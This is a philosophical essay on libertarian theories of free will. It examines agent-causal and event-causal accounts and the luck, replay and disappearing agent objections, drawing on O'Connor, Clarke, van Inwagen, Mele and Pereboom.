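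O'Connor offers a much more careful account. Suppose that Leo wants to keep his friend's trust. On the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from *Persons and Causes* (2000), this desire explains his decision to tell the truth if two conditions hold:

- (a) Before deciding, Leo had the desire, and he believed that telling the truth would satisfy it or help to satisfy it.
- (b) Leo causes the intention that he comes to have in deciding, and it is an intention to tell the truth here and now *in order to* satisfy that desire.

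Neither condition requires the desire to cause anything. The second condition connects the decision to the desire through the content of Leo's intention, which includes his purpose in telling the truth.

An example that the encyclopedia uses to discuss a similar account of Ginet's also helps to test O'Connor's conditions. A woman has left her glasses in the room where a friend is sleeping. She wants to get them back, and she also wants to wake him for company, but she knows that he needs the sleep. She decides to go in, believing that this will help her to do both. By O'Connor's conditions, she decides for the sake of the glasses if she intends to go in to get them, and not for the sake of company if her intention has nothing to do with waking him. But suppose that the wish for company led her to go in, while the wish for her glasses had no influence. Many philosophers would say that the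 glasses were then only a pretext, even if she sincerely intended to fetch them. O'Connor can't distinguish the pretext from the real reason in this way, because in his theory neither wish causes her to form the intention.

Richard Feldman and Andrei Buckareff argue that condition (b) is also too strong. Leo can act on a desire without having an intention *about* the desire, since he may be thinking only of his friend. O'Connor could allow the intention to refer to what Leo wants, his friend's trust, without referring to his desire for it. But people sometimes decide for a great many reasons after long deliberation, and it is hard to believe that the content of the intention includes all of those reasons.

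The most interesting objection compares Leo's decision with a brush fire. Lightning starts a fire during a drought. If the drought had not dried out the brush, the lightning would not have started the fire, or would have been less likely to. So the dryness of the brush helps to explain why the lightning caused a fire. The dryness could hardly help to explain this unless it had caused the lightning, the fire, or the lightning's causing the fire. And the explanation can be true without the fire's having any special feature.

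O'Connor's explanation of Leo's decision has the same structure. Leo corresponds to the lightning, his intention to the fire, and his desire to the dryness of the brush. But O'Connor says that the desire can explain why Leo caused the intention even if the desire didn't cause any part of what happened, as long as the intention has the right feature. According to the encyclopedia, no other complex event of this kind is explained this way.

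O'Connor might answer that an intention, unlike a fire, has a purpose, and that we can explain the intention by saying what its purpose is. He has also described agent-causal power as goal-directed in itself, a power to cause an intention in order to satisfy a desire or achieve an aim. This does distinguish intentions from fires, but it explains what Leo is aiming at better than it explains why he adopted that aim when he also had a desire to lie. If his desires make no causal contribution, it's unclear how the stronger one could make one decision more likely than the other.

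### Leo and his reasons together

The difficulty arises because O'Connor makes Leo the only cause of the intention. Clarke dropped this requirement in the 1990s. In his integrated account, Leo and his reasons are both necessary causes of the decision.

Suppose that, just before Leo decides, there is a probability of 0.6 that his recognising the reasons for honesty will cause him to decide to tell the truth, and a probability of 0.4 that his recognising the reasons for lying will cause him to decide to lie. (The figures are invented, and Clarke needs only that neither probability is zero.) Suppose also that, by a law of nature, neither decision can occur in these circumstances unless Leo causes it. The probability that Leo will cause the honest decision is then also 0.6, and the probability that he will cause the decision to lie is 0.4.

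The account combines the advantages of both theories. Clarke can explain acting for a reason exactly as an event-causal libertarian does, so the brush fire is no longer a problem. Both options stay open until Leo decides, and he can still be the origin of the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers dispute whether the two kinds of causation can work together like this, and whether the combination would give incompatibilists what they want.

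If a second Leo had the same reasons and the same probabilities, but only events caused his decisions, each Leo would tell the truth about 60 per cent of the time over many such decisions. We couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour, and Clarke doubts that there could be any empirical evidence for or against agent causation. Clarke thinks the first Leo has a further power to influence which of the open options becomes actual, though this power can't make honesty more likely. The second Leo's reasons also influence which option becomes actual, but the first Leo exercises some of the influence himself, and not just through events that involve him.

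The review of *Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* questions whether this is really more control. Agent-causal libertarians often complain that, on an event-causal account, the events that cause an action may not be up to the agent. But Clarke's Leo has no more control over those events than the second Leo does. His recognising the reasons for honesty is still a necessary cause of his decision, and if that recognition isn't up to him, the reviewer doubts that making Leo a necessary cause as well helps much.

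This objection seems too strong. People often control what happens by using things they don't control. A man who strikes a match can control whether it lights, even though he didn't control whether the room had oxygen. Leo has reasons on both sides, so controlling which ones he acts on doesn't require controlling which ones he has. The reviewer's complaint that Clarke's Leo acts only *partly* for reasons is no more convincing, since dry brush can explain a fire that also needed lightning.

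The harder problem is that the law ties Leo so closely to his reasons for honesty that they only ever cause the decision together. If we removed Leo as a separate cause, along with the law, everything else could go on as before. We can't settle from the numbers whether the decision would then be any less Leo's own, which is the original dispute. Clarke's account gives Leo an additional kind of control only if a person's causing something is different from events in that person causing it.

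### Clarke's doubts

Clarke came to doubt that this was possible. He proposed the integrated account in papers of 1993 and 1996 and set it out again in *Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, but by the end of that book he had rejected it. In a later paper he describes the account in the book as "presented (but not endorsed)".

He doubted that any substance, whether or not it is a person, could be a cause. One reason was C. D. Broad's old objection that an effect happens at a particular time, so its cause must also happen at a time, and Leo does not happen at a time.

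Another concerned probability. Undetermined causes usually affect how likely their effects are before the effects occur. Suppose that remembering his friend's reaction raised the probability of Leo's telling the truth from 0.4 to 0.6. It could do this because it happened at a certain moment, and the probability was different afterwards. Leo existed before, during and after that moment, so his existence can't account for the change. Clarke suspected that anything with a tendency to cause an event must be able to affect probabilities in this way, and that substances are therefore not fit to be causes.

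Clarke also thought that causation ought to work the same way everywhere. According to the review of *Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, when an event is the cause, an object's having a certain property at a certain time exerts the causal power, whereas when a substance is the cause, the object itself exerts it. Clarke found it implausible that the world should contain both kinds of causation. Causation would be uniform if every cause were a substance, but he thought that at least some causes were plainly events.

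Clarke regards these reasons as fairly strong but not decisive. If determinism would rule out free will but leave moral responsibility intact, he thinks a good event-causal account is all a libertarian needs. If determinism would rule out responsibility too, he thinks an event-causal account fails, because the mere absence of determinism can't make someone responsible who would not have been otherwise. Only the integrated account could then be adequate. Since that account needs a kind of causation that may well be impossible, Clarke doubts that anyone who holds this stronger form of incompatibilism can say that free will is possible.

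## Does indeterminism make a free choice a matter of luck?

On both accounts, nothing that happens before Leo decides guarantees that he will tell the truth. Libertarians think he could not be free otherwise. Since at least Hobbes, their critics have replied that a choice that isn't guaranteed is a matter of luck, and that nobody deserves praise or blame for luck. Balaguer thinks that philosophers developed the various kinds of libertarianism largely to get around this objection.

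### Two worlds that differ only at noon

Suppose that Leo decides at noon to tell the truth. Since his decision is undetermined, there is a possible world with the same laws and exactly the same history up to noon in which he decides to lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the luck argument that, applied to Leo, goes like this:

1. Before noon, the two worlds are exactly alike. Leo has the same character and the same reasons in both, and he deliberates in the same way.
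2. So nothing about Leo or the world before noon accounts for the difference between his telling the truth and his lying.
3. So this difference is just a matter of luck.
4. If the difference is just a matter of luck, Leo is not responsible for his decision.

On an event-causal account, Leo's reasons for honesty cause his decision to tell the truth in one world, and his reasons for lying cause his decision to lie in the other. On an agent-causal account, Leo himself causes each decision. The worlds are the same until noon on either account, so the argument applies equally to both.

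Kane tried to resist the first step by arguing that if the strength of an effort of will is indeterminate, it makes no sense to say that someone makes exactly the same effort in two worlds. Ishtiyaque Haji and Mele replied that the worlds need only be as similar as the indeterminacy allows. A critic can also drop the comparison between worlds and say that nothing before the choice accounts for why it went one way and not the other.

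The third step is the weak one, because "luck" can mean two things. If luck means only that nothing earlier explains the difference, the third step repeats the second, and the fourth begs the question against libertarians, who think such choices can be free. If luck means that Leo does not control the difference, the fourth step is plausible, but the third no longer follows. Leo might control the difference at noon by deciding, so the critic needs a further reason to think he doesn't.

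### A thousand replays

In "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000), Peter van Inwagen tried to show that an undetermined choice is a matter of luck. In his example, Alice makes an undetermined choice between lying and telling the truth, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly the state it was in one minute earlier and lets events run forward again. God does this a thousand times while we watch.

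Van Inwagen says that the ratio of truths to lies would almost certainly settle down to some value. In the simplest case, Alice tells the truth about half the time. Babakhanian (2024), in *Thomist Libertarianism is Committed to Mysterianism*, quotes his figures. After a hundred replays Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times, and after a thousand she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. (The totals are 101 and 1,001, presumably because they include her original choice.)

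Every replay starts from the same state, so no difference in the past can explain why Alice lies in some and not in others. If the proportion of replays in which she lies still settles near a half, that state seems to give each outcome an objective probability of about 0.5 every time. Van Inwagen thinks that watching the replays would convince us that the outcome of the next one was a matter of chance. But the original choice began from the same state, and nothing God did afterwards could have made it a matter of chance, so it must have been one already. Van Inwagen asks how we can then say that Alice was *able* to tell the truth and able to lie.

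Van Inwagen thinks agent causation makes no difference. Suppose that in each replay Alice herself causes the brain events that lead to a truth or a lie. The proportion of replays in which she tells the truth may still settle near a half, and it still seems to be a matter of chance which of these events she causes. Van Inwagen nevertheless believes that we have free will and that this argument must contain a mistake, but he can't find the mistake, so he calls free will a mystery.

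Critics have mostly accepted the description of the replays and disputed what follows from it. But Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, argues that the description is unjustified. Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, defends the thought experiment against her. Pruss (2022) separates three records we might observe. The proportion of truths might settle at some value between 0 and 1, Alice might do the same thing every time, or the proportion might keep changing. We have reason to expect the proportion to settle if the choice has the same probability in every replay. But the settled proportion was supposed to show that the choice has a fixed probability, and the fact that a choice is undetermined doesn't obviously guarantee that it has one.

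This doesn't much help most of the libertarians discussed so far. Balaguer requires Ralph's two options to be about equally probable, and Clarke's integrated account also gives Leo's options probabilities. And Alice wouldn't seem to have more control if the proportion of truths never settled. The stable ratio makes the objection vivid, but we can doubt her control without it, just because the same past can lead to either choice.

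Objective probabilities cause special trouble for agent-causal libertarians. Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020), in *Rolling back the Rollback Argument*, argue that such probabilities, if they are real, are incompatible with a kind of control that would stop free actions from being a matter of chance. They hold that we should posit objective probabilities only if they help explain something. Suppose Leo, on Clarke's account, has a 0.6 probability of telling the truth, and does so in about 600 of 1,000 replays. If the probability explains this figure, it is hard to see what Leo's control contributes, but if his control explains it, the probability seems to have nothing left to explain. An agent-causal libertarian could say that free choices have no objective probabilities, but would then have to explain how a strong reason can make a choice more likely.

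Balaguer accepts the stable ratio but denies that it is a problem. If God replayed Ralph's decision a hundred times, Ralph would move to New York in about fifty of the replays, but Balaguer says Ralph himself makes the choice in every one. We should also expect an even split from someone whose reasons for each option seem equally strong to him. If Ralph chose New York every time, we might suspect that something other than his conscious reasons was pushing him there. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the ratio itself shows a lack of control. But we should expect an even split from a coin too, so the critic can still ask how Ralph's choice differs from a coin toss.

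### Clara's wager

Laura Ekstrom objects that van Inwagen's argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "chance". In one sense, an event is a matter of chance if its probability was less than one. Alice's choice is a matter of chance in this sense, but we have no reason yet to think that this makes it unfree. In another sense, an event is a matter of chance if it happens unpredictably and without intention or purpose. Such an event is arguably not a free act, but Alice's choice is not a matter of chance in this sense, because she told the truth on purpose.

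Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, tries to state the problem without the words "chance" and "luck". He imagines a machine that uses quantum indeterminacy to light either a red or a white bulb, each with a probability of 0.5. When Clara turns the machine's key, it may be up to her that one of the bulbs lights, but it isn't up to anyone which one does. By turning the key, she also accepts a bet that doubles her stake if the red bulb lights and loses it if the white one does.

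Clara doesn't know that the scientists who built the machine put a smaller randomising device in her head while she was having a root canal. When it works, it scrambles the neural signals involved in her deliberation and then delivers a jolt that makes accepting and declining the bet equally probable. But it works only half the time. When it fails, she decides by her own deliberation, which happens to leave the two choices equally probable as well. There are therefore four possible outcomes, each with a probability of 0.25:

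| | Clara accepts the bet | Clara declines the bet |
|---|---|---|
| The device works | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The device fails | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the device works, few people would say that Clara's choice is up to her. Shabo challenges libertarians to explain how the choices they regard as free differ from randomised outcomes like this one.

An event-causal libertarian can answer that Clara's reasons cause her choice in the ordinary way when the device fails, whereas the jolt interferes when it works. This difference is real, and it may explain why only the choice made without the jolt is a decision made for reasons. But her reasons left the two options equally probable, just as the jolt would have. As Shabo points out, someone can perform an action without its being up to her which action she performs. Clara's reasons may show that the choice is her own action, but the libertarian must also show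 that she controls which choice she makes.

Clarke makes a similar comparison in his review of Franklin's book, crediting Mele with the idea. The processes that event-causal theories require may be so much like a truly indeterministic number generator that the agent has too little control over which option she takes to be responsible for it. Clarke notes that this worry doesn't rely on replays or on any claim about explanation. It also doesn't assume that indeterminism *reduces* control, so a libertarian can't answer it by showing that Leo has as much control as he would if determinism were true. Incompatibilists already think that much control would be too little.

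The comparison is not conclusive. A number generator has no reasons, whereas Leo understands what is wrong with lying and can act on that understanding. A compatibilist can say that this gives Leo control. An incompatibilist can't say so as easily, because Leo would understand the same things even if his choices were determined.

### Can Leo's reasons explain why he didn't lie?

Franklin argues that, if his theory is true, every directly free action has a contrastive explanation, that is, an explanation of why one thing happened *rather than* another. Clarke, who admires Franklin's replies to the luck argument, calls this reply "quite bold".

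The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler reply of the same kind. Leo's reasons for honesty made him more likely to tell the truth and caused his decision to do so. If he had lied, his reasons for lying would have made that decision more likely and caused it. Leo had both sets of reasons before noon, so whichever decision he makes, something about him before noon accounts for it. The second step of the luck argument is therefore false.

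This reply is most convincing when Leo does what he has most reason to do. Suppose he had a 0.9 probability of telling the truth and a 0.1 probability of lying, because he thought the reasons for honesty much stronger. If he tells the truth, the greater strength of those reasons seems to explain well why he didn't lie. If he lies, we can say what attracted him to lying, but not why that attraction prevailed over reasons he thought better. And if his reasons were as evenly balanced as Ralph's, they would not seem to explain why he made one choice rather than the other.

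A more basic difficulty with the reply is that Leo has the same reasons for honesty and for lying in both worlds. The worlds differ in which reasons cause his decision, but this difference arises only at noon, and the critic will say that it too is a matter of luck. The reply does show that neither decision would be an unintelligible accident like a muscle spasm, but not that Leo controls which decision he makes.

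Franklin has a better reply, which depends on where he puts the indeterminism. Once an archer has aimed well and released her arrow, she can do nothing more, and a gust of wind may still blow it off course, so whether she hits the target is partly luck. Kane's theory invites this comparison because the woman in his example makes an effort, and which choice results is then undetermined. On Franklin's theory, the indeterminism comes between Leo's reasons and his decision, so what is undetermined is what Leo will do, not how something he has already done will turn out. This rules out the archer's kind of luck. But it also means that Leo does nothing before deciding that could count as controlling which decision he makes, so Franklin must find all of that control in the decision itself.

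### A boy and his sister's toy

Mele begins his reply with a person's earlier actions, which help to form her character and desires and so affect what she is likely to do now. If a woman has spent years giving in to temptation, she may be responsible for the high probability that she will give in today. As people get older, they can become more responsible for how likely they are to act in various ways.

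Her earlier actions also had to be free, so we eventually reach the first free decisions of a small child. Mele imagines a boy who decides not to snatch a toy from his sister, although until that moment there was a chance he would decide to take it. Nobody would hold him *fully* responsible, but Mele thinks it implausible that he deserves no credit. Responsibility comes in degrees, and the luck argument is much less threatening if the boy needs to have only a little responsibility. Kane also thinks responsibility builds up from such small beginnings.

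The conclusion of the luck argument, however, is that the boy has no responsibility, since the difference between his two possible decisions is *just* a matter of luck. If the boy deserves a little credit, Mele's example is a counterexample to the argument, but we still don't know what is wrong with it. A critic can also explain why we want to praise him without supposing that he deserves it, because praise may encourage him to leave the toy alone next time.

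The build-up of responsibility also has a limit, because a person can be responsible for the probability of an outcome without controlling the outcome. If a man weights a die so that it lands on six nine times out of ten, he is responsible for that probability. When it lands on two, he may be responsible for having taken the risk, but he doesn't control the roll. Similarly, a woman's past may make her responsible for having a 90 per cent chance of giving in to temptation, but it doesn't show whether she controls what she does today.

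### Is causing a decision already controlling it?

Agent-causal libertarians can give a more direct reply. If Leo's causing a decision *is* his exercise of free will, the difference between the two worlds is a difference in how he exercises it, not just a matter of luck. Meghan Griffith defends agent-causal theories against the luck argument, and Pereboom gives a similar defence, although he doubts that agent causation exists.

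Pereboom considers an event G, which is an agent's causing a certain action at a certain time. Suppose that G is Leo's causing his decision at noon. G might not have occurred given the same past, so its occurrence can look like luck. But, as in O'Connor's answer to the regress, Leo exercises his control in causing the decision, not by first producing G. If we hold fixed both everything that happened before noon and Leo's exercise of his power, G occurs. In a world with the same past, G fails to occur only because Leo doesn't cause that decision there. Pereboom finds this reply convincing but admits that it is controversial.

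An obvious objection is that Leo exercises his power differently in the two worlds, so we can't explain the difference by holding that exercise fixed. But Pereboom is saying where Leo's control lies, which he can do without explaining the difference. Defenders of the luck argument look for that control only in what happened before noon. If Leo exercises control at noon, it is no surprise that two worlds with the same past can differ in how he exercises it.

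But an event-causal libertarian can give the same reply. On that account, Leo controls his decision when his reasons cause it in the right way, and this also happens at noon. If we hold fixed the past and the fact that his reasons for honesty cause his decision, he tells the truth. So the agent-causal reply defeats the luck argument only if causing a decision as a substance is in itself a form of control, and it favours the agent-causal account only if causation by Leo's reasons does not give him control. Pereboom accepts both claims because he thinks that an agent-cause can settle which decision occurs and that events cannot, and this matters much more to him than luck.

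### Does indeterminism add any control?

Other critics grant that indeterminism may not reduce an agent's control but object that it doesn't add any. If Leo lacks the control that responsibility requires when his reasons determine his decision, it is hard to see how he could gain it just because the same reasons might not have caused the decision. Clarke and Pereboom have both made this objection. Pereboom wrote in 2007 that the event-causal libertarian can add only "the relaxation of the causal net" to the deterministic picture.

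Kane answers that an undetermined agent has *dual control*, because she can exercise her control in either of two ways, whereas a determined agent can do so in only one. Franklin similarly holds that control depends on opportunities as well as abilities, so indeterminism can increase control by adding opportunities.

Agent-causal libertarians have usually thought that they don't need this answer, because their theory adds a new cause. But agent causation may be possible without indeterminism. Ned Markosian and Dana Nelkin have defended deterministic agent causation, on which Leo agent-causes his decision but earlier factors beyond his control determine that he will. O'Connor argues that this is impossible, but Murray's objections cast doubt on his argument.

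If deterministic agent causation is possible, there are four positions to compare:

| | Earlier factors determine Leo's decision | Earlier factors leave his decision open |
|---|---|---|
| Only events cause the decision | Event-causal compatibilism | Event-causal libertarianism |
| Leo causes the decision as a substance | Agent-causal compatibilism | Agent-causal libertarianism |

Franklin uses this comparison in *If Anyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist, then Everyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist* (2016). Agent-causal libertarians say that Leo lacks the control he needs if he is a determined agent-cause but can have it if he is an undetermined one. These two cases differ only in whether determinism holds, so agent-causal libertarians must accept that removing determinism can increase control. Franklin asks why it can't also do so when only events cause the decision, since the determined and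 undetermined cases differ in the same way there.

This argument persuaded Pereboom. He allows that an agent-cause might have the control that responsibility requires if it is undetermined, but would lack that control if it were determined. So he no longer accepts the general principle that merely removing determinism can't increase control in the relevant way. Without that principle, his objection to event-causal libertarianism fails.

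Franklin's argument doesn't show that removing determinism helps on both the agent-causal and event-causal accounts. Opening a cage frees a bird but not a stone, because only the bird can fly out. Similarly, an agent-causal libertarian can say that indeterminism lets a person use a power to choose between options, which the person lacks if only events cause the decision. Pereboom now holds a similar view. He still thinks event-causal libertarianism fails, but his reason is that it leaves the agent unable to settle what happens, not that indeterminism can never add control. He therefore needs a separate argument that events can't give Leo this power.

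Clarke, too, thinks there may be good responses to Franklin's challenge. He adds that the challenge won't trouble anyone who doubts that agent-causal theories provide more control than compatibilist ones. He also offers two replies to Franklin's claim that indeterminism increases control by giving people opportunities.

The first is that a change in someone's control need not be an increase. Suppose Leo judges honesty to be clearly best. If determinism is true and his judgement guarantees his decision, he can rely on himself to do what he thinks best. If the decision is undetermined, he gains an opportunity to lie but becomes less reliable, because he might lie against his own better judgement. Franklin would have to show that the gain is greater than the loss, or that responsibility requires the options but not the reliability. An incompatibilist may well believe the latter, but would then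 be relying on the argument that responsibility requires alternatives, not on a comparison of how much control Leo has.

Clarke's second rejoinder is that even if Leo has more control when his choice is undetermined than when it is determined, he may still have too little to deserve praise for telling the truth. Similarly, a passenger who can shout directions has more influence over where a taxi goes than one who is asleep, but is still not driving it.

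## Does the agent disappear if only events are causes?

Pereboom thinks that on an event-causal account nobody is in control when a free choice occurs. He directs this *disappearing agent argument* only at event-causal libertarians, and he believes it does not apply to agent-causal or noncausal theories.

### Honesty or a job

Suppose that Leo's moral motives favour telling the truth, while his prudential motives favour lying, because the truth could cost him his job. The two sets of motives are equally strong. Pereboom's argument, applied to Leo, goes like this:

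1. The events that could cause Leo's decision, such as his wanting to be honest and his wanting to keep his job, make the two decisions equally probable.
2. Events that make two decisions equally probable don't settle which of them occurs.
3. If event-causal libertarianism is true, only events are causally relevant to the decision.
4. So nothing settles which decision occurs, and in particular Leo doesn't.
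5. Leo is responsible for his decision, in the sense of deserving praise or blame just for having made it, only if he settles which decision occurs.
6. So Leo is not responsible for it.

Pereboom says the agent "disappears" as a metaphor, meaning that he is missing at the point where we expect him to settle the matter. Pereboom allows that Leo still makes a decision, which is why Clarke suggests calling this the "faded agent objection" instead.

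The argument doesn't depend on equal motives, though they make the case vivid. Clarke points out that if there is a problem when the probabilities are 50/50, there should also be one at 60/40 or 80/20. Pereboom agrees that the worry arises in unequal cases, and event-causal libertarians usually count those choices as free too.

If Leo's motives had determined his decision, they *would* have settled it. But Pereboom thinks manipulation cases like that of Diana and Ernie show that a determined Leo would not be responsible. So he regards settling as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility. Event-causal libertarians need indeterminism to avoid the manipulation problem, but Pereboom argues that, on their account, the agent then doesn't settle the decision.

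### What it takes to settle something

According to Pereboom's definition, a person settles which of her options occurs if and only if she determines which one occurs and makes the difference to which one does. "Determines" can't mean "causally guarantees in advance", because libertarians could then deny that freedom requires settling. People usually settle what they decide by settling what to do. An exception might be when an evangelist tells you that your eternal fate depends on whether you decide *now* to commit your life to Jesus, and you concentrate on the decision itself.

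Steward, who also uses the idea of settling, thinks people can settle only questions that are still open, which would make settling incompatible with determinism. Pereboom disagrees. Even if Leo's reasons determined his decision, he might have decided differently if his reasons had been different, and in that sense they made a difference.

This test of difference-making fails in a kind of case that Harry Frankfurt made famous. Suppose that a neuroscientist wants Leo to tell the truth and will interfere with his brain if he shows any sign of lying. Leo tells the truth for his own reasons, and the neuroscientist does nothing. Pereboom thinks that Leo settled the matter, although he would have told the truth even with different reasons. Following Carolina Sartorio, he notes that the *absence* of Leo's reasons would not have caused the decision, because the neuroscientist would have had to step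 in as well. He therefore offers two sufficient conditions for settling:

- **For event causation (S-EC):** a person settles whether an action occurs if certain reasons of hers cause it, and the absence of those reasons would not have caused it.
- **For agent causation (S-AC):** a person settles whether an action occurs if she, as an agent-cause, brings it about for certain reasons, and the absence of her doing so would not have caused it.

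Taken literally, the first condition defeats Pereboom's argument. If Leo tells the truth, his reasons for honesty caused his decision, even though they might not have. The absence of those reasons would not have caused it. So Leo meets S-EC, however evenly balanced his motives were. Pereboom must intend something stronger. He introduces the condition to capture difference-making, so perhaps he means that Leo's reasons fail to *determine* which decision occurs. But he says much less about this half of his definition.

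Meghan Griffith holds that settling a decision requires complete control, with no probability of failure. Mele replies that a small probability of failing to decide as one means to should be acceptable. In a review of Mele's *Aspects of Agency* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pereboom agrees with him. Pereboom even leaves open that events could settle a decision by nearly determining it, if all causation is by events.

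Suppose that Leo's reasons gave him a 0.99 probability of telling the truth. If he tells the truth, the events in him came close to determining his decision, so perhaps they settled it. If he lies, they can't have settled it, since they made lying very improbable. He could then have the control that responsibility requires when he does what he thinks right, but not when he does what he thinks wrong. Pereboom could avoid this strange result by saying that only agent-causes can settle undetermined decisions, but event-causal libertarians deny this.

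Philosophers also disagree about whether settling has to be conscious. Steward thinks acts without a full-fledged intention can be settlings, provided they are subordinate to the agent's conscious systems. *Agential Settling Requires a Conscious Intention* (2015) argues against this. Leo's decision is conscious and intentional, so it meets the requirement on either view.

### Settling and luck

Pereboom used to treat the problem of the disappearing agent as the same problem as luck. He now thinks it is more fundamental, because the power to settle what happens explains when the other objections to event-causal libertarianism succeed. He replies to the luck argument that an agent-cause who could have decided differently, given the same past, is not merely lucky. Franklin also persuaded him that removing determinism might give an agent-cause the control needed for responsibility. In both cases,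 the agent has the power to settle what happens. Pereboom concludes that the underlying problem with event-causal libertarianism is that agents lack this power, and that the disappearing agent argument identifies this problem most directly.

Clarke replies that the two problems are distinct, since an agent might settle his decision and still face the luck problem. Suppose that Leo settles at noon that he tells the truth, and that in another world with the same past he settles at noon that he lies. A critic can ask whether the difference in how he settles the matter is just luck, even if Leo causes his decision as a substance and no law of nature governs his doing so. Pereboom may have a good answer, but he needs a further argument to give it.

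Clarke notes that if settling were defined as whatever kind of control solves the luck problem, the disappearing agent argument would be useless for deciding whether event-causal libertarians can solve it. We would already have to know whether they can in order to know whether Leo settles anything.

Pereboom comes close to such a definition. Mele complains that some agent-causal theories avoid luck just by stipulating that exercises of the agent's power aren't lucky. Pereboom says in his review that this is nearly right, because the agent-causal power is essentially the power to settle, and the remaining question is whether it's plausible that we have it. He thinks there is reason to believe that we don't, at least in its libertarian form. So even if the argument shows that event-causal theories leave something out, it doesn't explain how an agent-cause supplies it.

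### Is making the decision enough?

Balaguer's reply to the thousand replays was that Ralph himself chooses in every one, and he gives the same reply to the disappearing agent objection. Ralph is torn, so the most we could hope for is that *he* does the picking. It would be odd to ask for a further fact that favors one option, since he would then no longer be choosing between equally balanced options. Balaguer adds that the conscious decision, which feels to Ralph like choosing, is an event that does settle which option he takes.

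Pereboom asks what "Ralph chooses" amounts to if only events are causes. Perhaps Ralph's decision to move to New York was caused by his wanting to star on Broadway and believing that the move would help. But his wanting to marry Robbi Anna and believing that staying would help were just as likely to cause a decision to stay. No other events are candidates for settling which decision occurs, and neither pair settles it. If Balaguer means that the decision settles the matter without any causal relation settling it, he has given up the view that control is causal. This isn't much of a problem for Balaguer, who is content with a partly noncausal theory. Pereboom objects that defenders of such theories speak of agents *making* things happen, which sounds causal.

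Clarke develops a similar reply in more detail, although he doesn't claim that event-causal libertarianism is true. Suppose nothing settles before noon whether Leo will decide to tell the truth, and at noon he decides to tell it. The question is then no longer open, so making the decision has settled it, in the ordinary sense of resolving it conclusively. Since Leo made the decision, Leo settled the question, and he didn't need to do anything else first. Pereboom had written as if earlier events would have to settle it, but no libertarian should accept that, because an undetermined choice is settled when the agent makes it.

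Pereboom grants that people can use the word this way, but he thinks the relation Clarke describes is not an exercise of control. Leo's decision makes it true that he decides to tell the truth, and making a proposition true is not the same as causing something. A coin's landing heads also resolves whether it lands heads, but this doesn't give the coin any control. Clarke can answer that a decision, unlike the fall of a coin, is something a person does intentionally. That is a good reason to call the decision Leo's own action, though it doesn't yet show that he controls which decision he makes.

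So a great deal depends on whether settling must be causal. Clarke considers what follows if it must, using an argument that Pereboom suggested to him in correspondence:

1. Leo's settling which decision he makes is a matter of his causing something.
2. If Leo's causing something consists in events' causing it, he settles the matter only if those events settle it.
3. Those events don't settle it, because they leave both decisions possible.
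4. So if Leo's causing something consists in events' causing it, he doesn't settle which decision he makes.

Clarke accepts the first and third premises and rejects the second. He borrows O'Connor's idea that a decision is the agent's *causing* of an intention, rather than something the agent causes. An event-causal libertarian can say that this causing consists in Leo's desires and beliefs causing the intention. The desires and beliefs might have occurred without causing it, so they don't settle the matter by themselves. But their causing the intention is the decision, so it could not have occurred without the decision. Leo can therefore settle the matter by causing an intention.

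Pereboom objects that Leo doesn't cause his decision on this view. Leo controls the decision because it is itself a causing, so Pereboom classifies the view as noncausal. He says the same of agent-causal theories with this structure. But the agent in O'Connor's theory does cause something, the intention, and it seems odd to call a theory noncausal when it identifies control with causing.

Pereboom prefers to say that the agent causes an action, such as raising his arm, and thereby also brings about his causing of it, which is his decision. In event-causal terms, the agent's motives cause the action and thereby cause the decision. Since the motives don't settle what he does, they don't settle what he decides either.

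This shows that the second premise holds on one causal account of decisions, but not that event-causal libertarians must adopt that account. Pereboom himself answered the luck argument by saying that an agent-cause exercises control in causing the decision, not through anything that happens earlier. Event-causal libertarians want to say the same about causation by Leo's reasons. Pereboom could deny them this by defining settling as requiring irreducible agent causation, but Clarke observes that event-causal libertarians would then have no reason to accept that freedom requires settling. If Pereboom doesn't define it that way, he needs an independent reason to think that causation by Leo's reasons can't be Leo's control.

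### Who sinks the free throw?

Mele replies with the example of Sam, a basketball player who can sink free throws and often does. Sam's intentions, beliefs and skills don't sink any, alone or together, because they can't. An event-causal libertarian can likewise say that agents, rather than events, make decisions. If Leo's deciding to tell the truth is enough for him to settle which decision he makes, and his deciding doesn't require agent causation, then his settling it doesn't either.

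Pereboom accepts Mele's way of speaking. Event-causal libertarians can say that Sam sinks free throws, just as astronomers can say that the sun rises. But on their view, "Sam sank the free throw" is true only because of causal relations among events, so Sam has no causal influence distinct from that of events involving him. In the case of Leo's decision, he has two equally strong sets of motives, and nothing in the causal relations among events settles which set he acts on.

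Mele's point is better than this answer suggests. Pereboom accepts that Leo can decide something on an event-causal account, although no desire or belief of his decides anything. So he must accept that something can be true of Leo without being true of any of the events that make it true. He therefore can't conclude that Leo doesn't settle which decision occurs just because no desire or belief does. He also needs the premise, which Clarke rejects, that Leo can settle something only if the events themselves settle it, though the same isn't true of deciding.

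In *On a Disappearing Agent Argument*, Mele (2024) still maintains that Pereboom hasn't shown that event-causal libertarianism leaves people with too little control over what they decide.

Ekstrom gives the example of a writer who decides to spend the afternoon working on her paper. She exercises her will by deciding for reasons, and so settles what she will do. Pereboom treats this reply like Mele's. It describes the writer in ordinary terms, and the problem returns when we ask which events caused her to work rather than do something else.

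But Ekstrom also argues that if an agent is present when her reasons deterministically cause her decision, it is hard to see why she should disappear when the same reasons cause it without guaranteeing it. In both cases her reasons produce the decision without needing anyone to give them causal power. Pereboom can answer that reasons settle a decision when they determine it but not when they leave it open. But a critic who thinks events can never fill the agent's role will say that the agent was missing in both cases.

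### Was anyone there in the first place?

Several philosophers take this more radical view and use a disappearing agent argument against every event-causal theory of action, including deterministic ones. Hu (2024), in *The Disappearing Agent and the Phenomenology of Agency*, describes the tension behind the argument. On the common-sense picture, people act in an intentional and controlled way that sets actions apart from other natural phenomena, whereas on the scientific picture, actions are not so different from other happenings and all causation is by events.

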